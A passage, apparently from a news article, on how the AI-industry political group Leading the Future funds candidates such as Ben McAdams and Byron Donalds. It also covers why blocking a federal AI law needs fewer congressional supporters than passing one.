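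The networks' money does not reliably predict how its recipients will vote either. Leading the Future was a major backer of Ben McAdams in Utah, who nevertheless wants federal guardrails. It also spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds in Florida, who then came out in favour of state regulation.

Leading the Future may not need them to agree with it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. It also needs the signature of a president who has rejected guardrails, or enough votes to override his veto. A group that wants no new law therefore needs far fewer supporters in Congress than a group that wants one.
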